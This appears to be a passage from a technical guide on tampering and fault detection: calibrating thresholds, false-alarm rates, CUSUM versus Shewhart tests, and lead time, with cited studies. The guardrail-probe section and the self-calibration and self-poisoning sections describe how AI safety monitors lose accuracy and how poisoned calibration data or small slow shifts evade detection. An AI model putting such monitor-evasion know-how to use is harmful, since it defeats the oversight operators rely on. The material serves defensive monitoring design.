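Let S₁ to Sₙ be the scores of n healthy runs and let the threshold be the largest of them. One more healthy run arrives with score Sₙ₊₁. It raises a false alarm only if its score is the highest of all n + 1. Since every order is equally likely, each of the n + 1 runs has the same chance of being the highest, and so

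P(false alarm in the new run) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

The sign is "at most" because two runs could tie for the highest score, and then neither exceeds the other. For a rate of 5 per cent, the engineer needs 1/(n + 1) to be 0.05, so n = 19. Eighteen runs are too few, since 1/19 is 5.3 per cent.

With more runs, the engineer can set the threshold at the k-th largest score, and the bound becomes k/(n + 1). *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) uses this rule to detect false data in pedestrian counts. It sets the threshold at the score ranked (1 − α)(n + 1) from the bottom, rounded up, where α is the allowed false-alarm rate. If that rank is higher than n, no finite threshold meets the target, and the detector can never raise an alarm. Jadhav and colleagues had a target of 10 per cent, which requires nine successful runs, but they had only five runs on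 real robot arms for setting the threshold. They therefore set that alarm to a 50 per cent target and reported no false-alarm rate for it. With the four healthy control runs per network variant in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, the lowest possible bound would be 20 per cent.

The bound on the false-alarm rate is an average over the healthy runs the engineer might have recorded, so the rate for any particular threshold may be higher or lower. If the runs are independent, a threshold at the maximum of n scores has a true rate above p with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, because all n scores must then have fallen in the lower 1 − p of the distribution. With 19 runs, the chance that the true rate exceeds 10 per cent is 0.9¹⁹, about 13.5 per cent. With 99 runs and the threshold at the fifth-largest score, that chance is only about 2.5 per cent, although the average rate is 5 per cent in both cases.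 *Foundational World Models* steadies its threshold by setting it on a random half of the healthy runs 32 times and averaging the results.

Giving each run one score also reduces the number of healthy runs needed. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which is about detecting when image generators reproduce their training pictures, compares this method with setting a separate threshold for each step and dividing the allowed false alarm rate equally among the steps. For a run of 50 steps and a total rate of 5 per cent, each step gets 0.1 per cent. By the arithmetic above, that takes 999 healthy runs, compared with 19 for a single threshold on the maximum.

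### What a held-out test can show

Suppose the detector raises no alarm on any of the held-out runs. If its true rate per run were 5 per cent, the chance of that would be 0.95 for one run and 0.95ᵐ for m independent runs. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 5 per cent, the engineer needs this chance to be no more than 5 per cent:

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

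An engineer needs 59 independent healthy runs without a false alarm to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a fixed threshold's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent. Ten such runs only show that the rate is below about 26 per cent, and nineteen that it is below about 15 per cent. To allow for one false alarm, the engineer has to plan 93 runs from the start, because adding runs after an unwelcome result until the target is met makes the stated confidence false.

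| False-alarm rate per run | Healthy runs to set the threshold | Held-out runs with no alarm, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Setting the threshold at the maximum of 59 runs gives the same confidence before any test, since the formula (1 − p)ⁿ is the same. The held-out runs check the assumption behind the formula, which is that new runs are exchangeable with those that set the threshold. If the threshold drives all took place in July and the held-out drives in January, cold tyres and thick oil may cause alarms that the formula did not allow for. The held-out runs should therefore match the detector's working conditions as closely as possible, and preferably come later than the runs that set the threshold. *Foundational World Models* lists changed surroundings, operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why its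 guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* sets thresholds on tasks the robot has practised and applies them to new ones, where it describes exchangeability as only approximate.

The car can complete the required 78 simulated drives in a night, but the support model needs much longer. If one fine-tuning run takes six hours, 19 runs for the threshold and 59 for the test take 468 hours of computing, probably far more than the company used for the model itself. For this reason, studies of training runs often have only a few healthy runs. Three or four runs are too few to support a claim of a low false-alarm rate without an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

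### Several signals at once

An operator usually monitors several signals. The company might follow five during fine-tuning, such as the loss on a probe set and the size of the weight updates, and test each for unusual rises and unusual falls, which makes ten one-sided tests. If each test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a healthy run is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

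The simplest correction divides the allowed false-alarm rate among the tests. The chance that at least one test alarms is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if the signals are dependent, so ten tests at 0.5 per cent each keep the total at or below 5 per cent. For each test, 1/(n + 1) must then be 0.005, which takes 199 healthy runs, and all ten tests can use the same runs. 59 clean runs are still enough for the held-out test, because it counts only whether each run sets off any alarm.

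An engineer who can't collect 199 runs can combine the signals into one score by scaling each signal by its spread in the fitting runs and taking the largest value across all signals and steps. A single threshold on this score needs only 19 runs, but one erratic signal can raise the threshold for the other four. In the pedestrian study, the researchers add two residuals, one for the gap between predicted and received counts and one for violations of a conservation law, with an adjustable weight on the second. That weight has to be fixed before the threshold runs are collected, for the same reason as the spreads.

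### When the healthy system changes

A threshold set from healthy runs reflects the system as it was when the engineer recorded them. Systems change legitimately, and researchers have long disagreed about how to set the threshold when they do. In *An RL-Based Adaptive Detection Strategy to Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koley, Adhikary and Dey (2021) argued against constant thresholds in control systems because they may flag measurement noise as an attack and still miss small injected errors. They trained a reinforcement-learning agent to choose the threshold and the length of the chi-squared window at every step, rewarding detections, penalising false alarms and capping the false-alarm rate. A second agent generated the attacks used in training, so how well the detector handles other kinds of tampering depends on how varied those attacks were.

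The clearest measurement of a fixed threshold becoming unreliable comes from language models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied probes, small linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations and flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of benign prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a newer release without changing the probe or its threshold. In 18 comparisons across 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate per benign prompt at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

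The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B. AUROC, the usual quality measure, fell by only 0.0058. It is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but pushes more benign prompts over the threshold. If scores are normally distributed, a shift of one standard deviation raises a 1 per cent rate to about 9 per cent. In the comparison that went the other way, the probe's detection of harmful prompts fell from 74 to 37 per cent, again with almost no change in AUROC.

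Eight of the ten rises occurred in the first phase of the study, where nearly all the updates turned base models into instruction-following ones. Updates between instruction-following models mostly left the threshold usable. Shire and Kim warn that the two phases also used different input formats, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

Running stored benign prompts through the new model and recomputing the 1 per cent threshold brought the false-alarm rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the first phase. This requires no new labels, but the stored prompts need protection from tampering, because replacing 1 per cent of them with high-scoring harmful prompts left the probe flagging under 2 per cent of harmful prompts.

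A new threshold can't repair a detector that no longer ranks runs correctly. Jadhav and colleagues found this in recordings of real robot arms. After a switch to a new task or controller version, the chance that an unchanged monitor scored a failing run above a successful one fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Guessing would give 0.5. Moving the threshold changes the balance between false alarms and missed failures, but no threshold separates two groups whose scores overlap almost completely.

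### Thresholds that update themselves

The alternative is to let the threshold move as data comes in. A common rule is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η·(e_t − α)

where q is the threshold, e is 1 if the detector alarmed at step t and 0 if not, α is the target rate and η sets how fast the threshold moves. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.02, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.019 and each quiet step lowers it by 0.001, so the two balance when 5 per cent of steps raise an alarm. The rule holds the long-run alarm rate at 5 per cent whatever the data look like, as long as the threshold stays within bounds.

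*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates how alarms respond to a fault when the threshold keeps adjusting. A lasting fault of size δ produces about δ/η extra alarms in total. If the car's speed sensor suddenly reads 0.5 km/h too high, the operator gets 25 extra alarms. By then the threshold has risen by 0.5 km/h, and the alarm rate is back at 5 per cent with the sensor still wrong. If the error grows by c at each step, the alarm rate rises by c/η and stays there. A sensor error that grows by 0.0001 km/h per reading raises the rate from 5 to 5.5 per cent. At ten readings a second, the error reaches 5 km/h in under an hour and a half, which is visible degradation by the limit set earlier, and the alarm rate is still 5.5 per cent.

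If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 km/h, Atarmla's formula implies that an operator who counted alarms with properly set limits could detect the extra half a percentage point in roughly 3,000 readings, or five minutes. But harmless drift at the same speed produces the same extra alarms, and Atarmla proves that this limits every detector. If a detector has to tolerate drift of up to v per step in either direction, it can miss a fault growing at up to 2v per step, because healthy drift of v the other way would leave a net change of at most v per step, which the detector must accept.

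Jadhav and colleagues tested which runs to use when adjusting the threshold of a monitor for robot arms. The arms are controlled by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Operators learn after every run whether the task succeeded. One version of the monitor adjusted the threshold after every run, and the other only after successful runs. Both had a target of 10 per cent.

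| Threshold moves after | Successful runs with a (false) alarm | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 0.5% | 29.4% |
| Successful runs only | 8.2% | 94.1% |

The first version fails because it counts correct alarms as well as false ones. Each correctly flagged failure pushes the threshold up, until only about one run in ten sets off an alarm. If about a third of the runs failed, the two figures in the first row combine to give almost exactly that 10 per cent.

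Even with learning only from successes, the false-alarm rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when two kinds of drift arrived together, such as dimmer light and recoloured objects. The mathematical guarantee covers the average over a whole deployment, with a margin of 21 divided by the number of successful runs, so it permits bad stretches. A larger problem for detecting tampering is that the method relies on a run's outcome to identify false alarms. If a tampered controller still does its job, the run succeeds, so the rule would treat an alarm on it as false and raise the threshold. Until performance visibly degrades, outcomes therefore cannot show which runs to leave out when setting the threshold.

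Detectors that learn from their own decisions can fail more completely. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies detectors that store inputs they classify as abnormal in a memory bank and score new inputs partly by their resemblance to the bank. If a normal input gets in by mistake, similar normal inputs score as more abnormal, and some of them get in too. Balachandran models the chance that the next admission is a mistake as a + b·ρ, where ρ is the share of mistakes already in the bank. When b is below 1, the share settles at a/(1 − b), capped at 1. With a = 0.05, a tenth of the bank ends up wrong if b = 0.5, and all of it does if b = 0.95.

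Across 96 combinations of data and encoder, Balachandran measured b between 0.93 and 0.96. When abnormal inputs were rare and came in bursts, more than 90 per cent of the bank of supposedly abnormal inputs was normal, and the detectors' AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detectors left frozen. Admitting inputs only on evidence from a frozen reserve of healthy data kept the share of mistakes at or below 11 per cent. These numbers don't carry over to the car, because the tests covered images, text and documents but no control systems, and used a bank of examples rather than a single threshold. The feedback does carry over, because in both cases the detector's past decisions change what it will accept next.

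Balachandran's frozen detectors, set to flag 10 per cent of normal inputs, flagged 19.4 per cent of them because the new data differed slightly from the data used to set the threshold. Balachandran also proves that no method can always distinguish harmless drift from a small share of abnormal inputs using unlabelled data alone, since both can produce identical streams. When abnormal inputs make up 5 per cent of the stream, a detector that keeps its false-alarm rate at 10 per cent under such drift can, in the worst case, catch no more than 69 per cent of them.

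The researchers in the pedestrian study chose an updating threshold because foot traffic changes with the seasons, and accepted that the method then only approximates its finite-sample guarantee. For detecting tampering, the evidence favours a fixed threshold that someone re-sets only after each authorised change, using healthy data kept under a hash. Re-setting assumes the new system is healthy, so any checks on the update have to come first. For a probe on the support model, re-setting means running a file of stored prompts through the new model. A new controller for the car drives differently, so the engineer may need another 19 drives to set the threshold and another 59 to test it.

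## False alarms and detection delay

A threshold set from healthy runs limits how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how long it takes to detect tampering. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection, so an engineer has to judge a detector on both its false alarm rate and its delay.

### Five measures of one detector

Suppose a detector on the car checks each speed residual separately and raises an alarm when one is more than 3.72 standard deviations above zero. Without tampering, the residuals are independent and normally distributed. The car takes ten readings a second, and a drive lasts an hour. Tampering then makes the speed sensor read one standard deviation too high.

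| Measure | What it counts | This detector |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per step | Share of healthy readings that raise an alarm | 0.01% |
| False-alarm rate per run | Share of healthy drives with at least one alarm | 97% |
| Mean time to false alarm | Average number of readings before an alarm on a healthy car | 10,000 (17 minutes) |
| Detection delay | Readings from the change to the alarm | About 300 on average (30 seconds) |
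| Missed-detection rate | Share of changes that pass without an alarm | 72% if the change lasts 10 seconds, almost 0% if it lasts an hour |

A detector that averages one false alarm in 10,000 readings gives the driver one on nearly every trip. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent per drive would require a mean time to false alarm of about 700,000 readings, or 19.5 hours of driving. The detector is also good at finding lasting sensor errors but poor at finding ten-second ones.

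If steps are independent and each has a false-alarm rate p, the mean time to false alarm is 1/p steps, and the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) studies a factory line that is checked thirty times an hour. Limits at three standard deviations on either side of the mean have a false-alarm rate of 0.0027 per check, so the mean time to false alarm is 370 checks, or 12.3 hours. However, the line's readings were autocorrelated, and the study found that a chart with these limits would have stopped production far more often than the factory's own rules did.

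Dependence between steps can at most roughly halve the mean time to false alarm. If every step has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the chance of an alarm within the first m steps is at most mα, however the steps are related. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) derives from this a mean time of at least 1/(2α) + 1/2. For α = 0.0027 that is 186 checks, compared with about 370 for independent steps. If healthy runs produce alarms much more often than that, the assumed per-step rate is wrong, for example because the engineer set the limits from a single drive.

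Many false alarms also come well before the mean time to a false alarm. On a healthy system, the time to the first one roughly follows an exponential distribution, so about 63 per cent of healthy systems alarm before the mean time. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016), a study of heart-attack patients, calculates that with a mean of 180 measurements, 28 per cent of patients with no change would set off an alarm within the first 60.

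### One reading at a time, or a running total

The detector in the table is a Shewhart test, named after Walter Shewhart, who developed control charts for factories. A CUSUM test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, instead keeps a running total of the evidence for a change.

For each reading x, the test computes how much better the changed distribution f₁ explains it than the healthy distribution f₀:

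Z = log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

It adds this to the total, resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and alarms when the total reaches a threshold h:

W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n)

If healthy readings are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and tampering shifts the mean to m, then Z = m·x − m²/2. For a shift of 1, the test subtracts 0.5 from each reading and adds the result to the total. In the following example, tampering starts at reading 5 and h is 4.

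| Reading | x | x − 0.5 | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 10 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 2.5 |
| 11 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 4.1 (alarm) |

CUSUM alarms on the seventh tampered reading. A Shewhart test with a limit of 3 never alarms because the largest reading is 2.1. The reset to zero prevents a long healthy period from building up a large negative total that a later change would have to cancel before triggering an alarm. This version detects only upward shifts. Running a second total on −x also detects downward shifts, but it roughly halves the mean time to false alarm.

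### How much delay a rarer false alarm costs

On average, Z is −m²/2 before the change and +m²/2 after it. The quantity I = m²/2 therefore measures how much evidence each tampered reading provides. If the total moved continuously instead of jumping at each reading (the Brownian approximation), the two averages would be:

mean time to false alarm ≈ (e^h − h − 1)/I

detection delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h)/I

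This delay is calculated with the total at zero when the tampering begins. The mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the threshold h, while the delay grows only linearly, so a modest extra delay makes false alarms much rarer.

For a shift of 1, I is 0.5. A mean time to false alarm of 10,000 readings requires e^h − h − 1 = 5,000, so h is about 8.52 and the delay is (8.52 − 1)/0.5, or about 15 readings. For a shift of 0.1, I is 0.005. With the same mean time to false alarm, h is about 4.01 and the delay is about 600 readings.

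The table compares CUSUM, tuned to each shift, with a one-sided Shewhart test at the same mean time to false alarm. All delays are in readings.

| Mean time to false alarm | CUSUM, shift 1 | Shewhart, shift 1 | CUSUM, shift 0.1 | Shewhart, shift 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 55 | 240 | 720 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 300 | 600 | 6,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 11,500 | 1,500 | 610,000 |

At a shift of 1, making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds 14 readings to CUSUM's detection delay but makes the Shewhart test about 200 times slower. At a shift of 0.1, the Shewhart test raises an alarm hardly any sooner on a tampered car than on an untampered one.

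The formulas are less accurate for setting the threshold than for predicting the delay. With h = 4, as in the worked example, they give a mean time to false alarm of about 100 readings, but the true mean is above 300 because the total jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it. Setting h from healthy runs avoids this error.

CUSUM also needs a value for m, the size of the shift, which the engineer rarely knows in advance. If a CUSUM is tuned to a shift of 1 but the actual shift is 0.1, each tampered reading changes the total by 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 readings, detection then takes about 2,800 readings, compared with 600 for a CUSUM tuned to 0.1. The opposite mistake adds less delay, since a CUSUM tuned to 0.1 detects a shift of 1 in about 42 readings instead of 15. This favours tuning to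 the smallest shift that matters, particularly as an attacker can keep the shift small to delay detection.

Shewhart charts, which test each reading separately, suit large, abrupt shifts, while CUSUM charts suit small, persistent ones, according to a statistics course at the University of the Aegean. With the limit of 3.72, a shift of 4 standard deviations sets off the Shewhart test after 1.6 readings on average, while a CUSUM tuned to a shift of 1 standard deviation usually needs two or three. An engineer can run both, but has to divide the allowed false alarms between them.

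Small shifts matter because a Kalman filter, as described earlier, can leave only 0.05 km/h of a 1 km/h sensor error in the residual. If the residual's noise has a standard deviation of 1 km/h, a CUSUM tuned to a 0.05 km/h shift takes about 1,500 readings, or two and a half minutes, to detect it when the mean time to false alarm is 10,000 readings. The Shewhart test is unlikely to detect the shift at all.

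### What Page, Lorden and Moustakides established

Page judged his test by two averages, the number of readings before a false alarm and the number needed to detect a change present from the first reading. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the field, notes that the second average gives little information about the delay for changes that begin later. For a given mean time to false alarm, no test can have the shortest delay for every possible starting time, so statisticians had to decide which delay to minimise.

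Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, chose the worst case. He took the average delay for the least favourable starting time and the least favourable readings before it. For CUSUM, that means a total of zero when the change begins, because any positive total gives the test a head start. He then considered all tests with a mean time to false alarm of at least γ and proved that, as γ grows, none can have a worst-case delay much shorter than

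log γ / I

CUSUM with h = log γ achieves this. Bartroff and Tartakovsky write in *Beyond boundaries* (2024) that much of Lorden's early work on detecting changes came out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

Lorden's formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. For γ = 10,000 and a shift of 1, it gives 18 readings, close to the 15 calculated above. For a shift of 0.1, it gives about 1,840 readings, about three times the 600 from the more detailed approximation.

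In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM has exactly the shortest worst-case delay for every γ of at least 1, not only for large γ, as long as its threshold makes the mean time to false alarm equal to γ. The proof requires independent readings and known distributions before and after the change. According to *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026), treating each as a single known distribution greatly oversimplifies practice. An engineer may know the healthy distribution fairly well from recorded drives, but can only guess how tampering will change it.

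Later work relaxes some of these conditions. The 2025 review describes a 1998 result by T. L. Lai, who showed that CUSUM remains nearly optimal for dependent readings when false alarms are rare, if the evidence per reading settles at a steady average after the change. Computing the total then takes more work, because the simple recursion generally no longer applies. *RoS-Guard* (Zhu, Huang and Yang, 2026) keeps Lorden's goal but allows the system model to lie anywhere within a stated range instead of assuming it is exact. Its test looks for false data in systems such as power grids, where an exact model is unrealistic because changes in the surroundings alter the electrical properties of the lines.

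Which test performs best also depends on the delay measure. *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Pollak, 1985) used the average delay given that no alarm has sounded before the change, which is less pessimistic than Lorden's measure. The Shiryaev–Roberts test, which adds up the evidence over every possible starting time, comes very close to the best possible result on Pollak's measure. CUSUM keeps only the evidence for the most likely starting time. A claim that a detector is optimal therefore needs to include the delay measure and the assumptions about the data.

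### The trade-off in training, and runs with no alarm

Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay while two agents were learning together. One agent saw the colour of a goal and sent a message to the other, which had to read it and move to the goal. After episode 20,000 of 40,000, the researchers changed either the landmark colours or the reward function. An attacker with access to the training code could also change the reward function.

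All three of their detectors tracked the return, which is the total reward per episode, and tested whether recent values came from a different distribution than earlier ones. One used raw returns, another smoothed them over eight episodes, and the third, PPR, also turned the smoothed returns into a measure of how sharply they were changing. The table gives averages over three training runs per change, except where a detector found the change in only one run.

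| Detector | Delay after reward change (episodes) | Alarms before reward change | Delay after colour change (episodes) | Alarms before colour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
| PPR | 251 | 11 | 262 | 8 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 (1 run of 3) | 0 | 4,178 (1 run of 3) | 0.3 |

Smoothed returns have the shortest delay, but that figure is almost worthless because the detector raises alarms so often. It raised 300 in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes on average, so a detector that ignored the change but raised alarms at the same rate would raise one about 67 episodes after it. The measured delays were 52 and 104 episodes, one shorter than that and one longer. The detector also raised about as many alarms after the change as before it.

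PPR provides better evidence because it alarmed only about once every 1,900 episodes before the reward change, so an unrelated alarm would occur in a span of 251 episodes only about one time in eight. But it raised roughly ten more alarms after its first correct one, and an operator would have had to pick the useful alarm out of about 23. The researchers count every alarm before the change as false, but the agents were still learning, so some of those alarms may reflect real changes in the returns.

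The researchers also varied PPR's settings. Giving recent changes less weight cut the delay after the colour change from 262 to 142 episodes but raised the number of alarms before the change from 8 to 44. With the greatest weight on recent changes, PPR never raised an alarm in three runs. Smoothing over ten episodes instead of eight raised the delay to 1,100 episodes without reducing the alarms before the change, so a longer delay does not always mean fewer false alarms. The researchers compared these settings on the same three seeds they used for the main colour-change result, which makes that result less reliable than a held-out test.

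Saberi Khomami and Vassileva average the delay only over runs in which the detector found the change, and they report how many those were. The delay of 4,178 episodes for raw returns therefore comes from one run and excludes two in which the detector missed the change. Under this method, a detector that misses the hard cases can have a shorter average delay than one that finds them late.

One remedy is the truncated average run length, a measure used for short production runs in factories. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026) uses this measure, which counts a run of I inspections with no alarm as I + 1. The training runs had 20,000 episodes left after the change, so a miss counts as 20,001. Including misses this way raises the average delay for raw returns from 4,178 to about 14,700 episodes for the colour change, and from 18,424 to about 19,500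 for the reward change. These averages are lower bounds because we don't know when the missing alarms would have come if training had continued.

The same count works for healthy runs. The paper recommends a truncated average equal to I, which allows far fewer false alarms than its description of a chart that "signals roughly once over the run" on a healthy process. Because a silent run counts as I + 1, false alarms can lower the average by only one inspection. If a fine-tuning run has 40 checkpoints and false alarms are spread evenly over it, each one shortens the count by about 20, so only about one healthy run in 20 can have a false alarm.

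### When most alarms are false

Even a detector with low error rates produces mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose it alarms on 1 per cent of healthy runs and detects 90 per cent of tampered ones, and one run in 10,000 is tampered with. In a million runs:

- 100 runs are tampered with, and the detector finds 90 of them.
- 999,900 runs are healthy, and 9,999 of them set off a false alarm.

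Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9 per cent) are true. Detecting every tampered run would raise this only to 1 per cent, because almost all the alarms come from healthy runs. If one run in 100 were tampered with, about 48 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be true. The real frequency of tampering is unknown for most systems, so an operator cannot work out from a detector's error rates alone how likely an alarm is to be true.

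Some researchers define the "false alarm rate" as the share of alarms that are false. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) uses this definition for a network of African weather stations, where each false alarm may send a technician to a working rain gauge. By this definition, the detector above has a false alarm rate of 99.1 per cent, not 1 per cent. Other work, including the survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), defines the rate as the reciprocal of the mean time to false alarm. Two published rates may therefore not be comparable even if both are correct.

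Tematelewo's rain gauges also show that the delay can depend on the fault itself. A blocked gauge reports zero rain, which is the correct reading on most days in most places. In dry weather, no detector can distinguish it from a working gauge, so the delay depends partly on when it next rains nearby. Tematelewo plots delay against the false-alarm rate at a fixed missed-alarm rate, so an operator can see all three together.

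For half the alarms to be true in the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009 per cent per run. With a threshold at the highest healthy score, that takes about 11,000 healthy runs. An easier option is to run a second check on each run that sets off the first alarm. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so 45 per cent are true. Independence is hard to arrange. For example, two residuals that depend on the same estimate of the road's slope would be wrong on the same hill. Comparing the car's weight file with its stored hash is a better second check, but it only reveals changes to the file.

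### Alarms on runs that succeed

Sometimes it isn't clear whether an alarm is false. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, monitored a vision-language-action model that controlled simulated robot arms on four tasks. They first measured the time by which three quarters of successful training runs had finished. The monitor starts watching at 1.2 times that time, or between 148 and 183 steps, and raises an alarm if the arm's motion then collapses.

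The monitor detected all 208 failures in 400 held-out runs, so it probably misses fewer than 2 per cent of failures. It also raised false alarms on 18 per cent of the successful runs, with rates ranging from 3 per cent on one task to 37 per cent on another.

The zero missed-detection rate is less impressive than it looks, because a robot that never finishes its task will always pass the time limit, and then it only has to slow down to trigger the alarm. The design also causes a delay that the missed-detection rate doesn't measure. An arm that gets stuck at step 20 can't trigger the alarm until well past step 100.

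The other alarms came in runs that Sheng and colleagues call "self-healing". These alarms were wrong as predictions of failure but may have been right as reports that the arm had stalled, so whether they were false depends on what the monitor is supposed to detect. The outcomes were also partly luck, because the model chooses its actions at random. Three runs from the same starting scene gave different outcomes in 39 to 60 per cent of scenes, depending on the task. When the researchers reran failed attempts to hit a block with a hammer, 43.2 per cent succeeded. A second run could therefore have turned some true alarms into false ones and some false alarms into true ones.

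The same question came up with patients in the potassium study, and the results suggest a way to test it. Within 60 measurements, 39 per cent of survivors set off an alarm, compared with the 28 per cent calculated for unchanged patients. With a higher threshold, 23 per cent did, compared with a calculated 5 per cent. The researchers concluded that potassium had really changed in some survivors, though less than in patients who died. An excess like this could also mean that the assumed noise was wrong, so it is strong evidence of real change only if the same detector alarms at the expected rate on data known to be unchanged.

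A tampered car may still hold its speed, so the outcome of a run is a poor basis for scoring a tampering detector, just as it could not show which runs should move an updating threshold. Scoring by outcome would also reward a detector that waits until performance degrades. Researchers therefore need test runs in which they made the change themselves and know when it began.

In the robot study, about 86 per cent of the alarms were on failing runs, partly because more than half the runs failed. If the robot had failed only once in 100 runs and the detector's error rates had stayed the same, that share would have been about 5 per cent.

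Fewer false alarms are not always worth having, because it depends on what the operator does after an alarm. In the main experiment, a small network took over the arm for 40 steps after each alarm and then handed control back. On the hammer task, 63.5 per cent of runs that had failed without this help succeeded with it, and 29.1 per cent of runs that had succeeded without it failed. By this measure, ignoring an alarm pays only if the chance that the run would have succeeded anyway is above

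63.5 / (63.5 + 29.1) = 68.6 per cent

Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the self-healing runs, but at best 63.3 per cent of the alarms it suppressed were on such runs. Suppressing those alarms would have lost more rescues than it saved successful runs. The break-even point is approximate because their figures include the model's ordinary variation between runs. It would also differ for an operator who has to stop a car or restart a six-hour training run after every alarm.

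## Lead time: does the alarm come before the output gets worse?

An alarm is most useful if it leaves time to act. Detection delay can't show whether it does, because it runs from the tampering to the alarm and ignores what happens to the output. Lead time runs from the alarm to visible degradation:

lead time = time from the change to visible degradation − detection delay

Suppose tampering pushes the car's tracking error past 5 km/h after 30 minutes, and a detector raises an alarm after 10. The lead time is 20 minutes. If the tampering instead pushes the error past 5 km/h after 4 minutes and the detector still takes 10, the lead time is −6 minutes.

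### How the limit on the output changes the lead time

In the earlier pump example, an alarm on the drive signal sounds after 9.1 hours. The flow falls short of its target by about 0.001/b², where b is the pump's remaining gain, so an operator with a very precise flow meter could set a much tighter limit than 0.95.

| Flow below this limit counts as degraded | Time of visible degradation | Lead time of the alarm |
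|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 52.5 hours | +43.4 hours |
| 0.998 | 29.3 hours | +20.2 hours |
| 0.9988 | 8.7 hours | −0.4 hours |

The pump and the alarm are the same in all three rows. The tightest limit is practical only if the flow meter's noise is far below 0.001. Otherwise, noise would keep pushing a healthy pump past that limit.

An alarm can come before visible degradation because the control loop is compensating for the tampering and the output has hardly changed. It can also come first because the output got worse immediately, but by less than its normal fluctuations. In that case, a less noisy measure of the output would show the loss sooner, and the lead time would shrink or vanish.

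### Interaction signals compared with reward

The largest reported advantage over an output measure comes from Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*. Their monitor, the Information Digital Twin, uses only what an agent observes (S), what it does (A) and what it observes next (S′). It has no access to the reward or the network's weights. Its main quantity is

P = MI(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

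H is entropy, the uncertainty in a variable, measured in bits. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′. If S and A carry 2 bits each and together fully determine a 4-bit S′, P is 4/8 = 0.5, the highest possible value. If knowing S and A removes only half of the uncertainty about S′, P is 0.25. The monitor also tracks the uncertainty left in S′ given S and A (Hf), the uncertainty left in S and A given S′ (Hb), and the difference between the two.

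The researchers trained 21 agents to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then froze their weights. Each test lasted 50 episodes, or about 50,000 steps. From episode 15, they introduced one of eight changes: action noise of 1, 3 or 4 per cent, observation noise of 1 or 3 per cent, a push of 5 or 10 newtons, or a 10 per cent increase in gravity. Testing each agent with each change made 168 trials.

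They computed every signal over 300-step windows, starting a new window every 50 steps. They calculated each signal's mean and standard deviation from the 14 unchanged episodes and raised an alarm when the signal moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. They applied the same rule to reward, averaged over the same windows.

| Signal | Trials detected | Median windows from change to alarm |
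|---|---|---|
| Any of the four interaction signals | 89.3% | 42 |
| P | 73.2% | 74 |
| Hf | 70.8% | 69 |
| Hb | 69.6% | 75 |
| Hf − Hb | 69.0% | 67 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

The monitor's 42 windows are 2,100 steps, or about two episodes, and the 184 windows for reward are about nine episodes.

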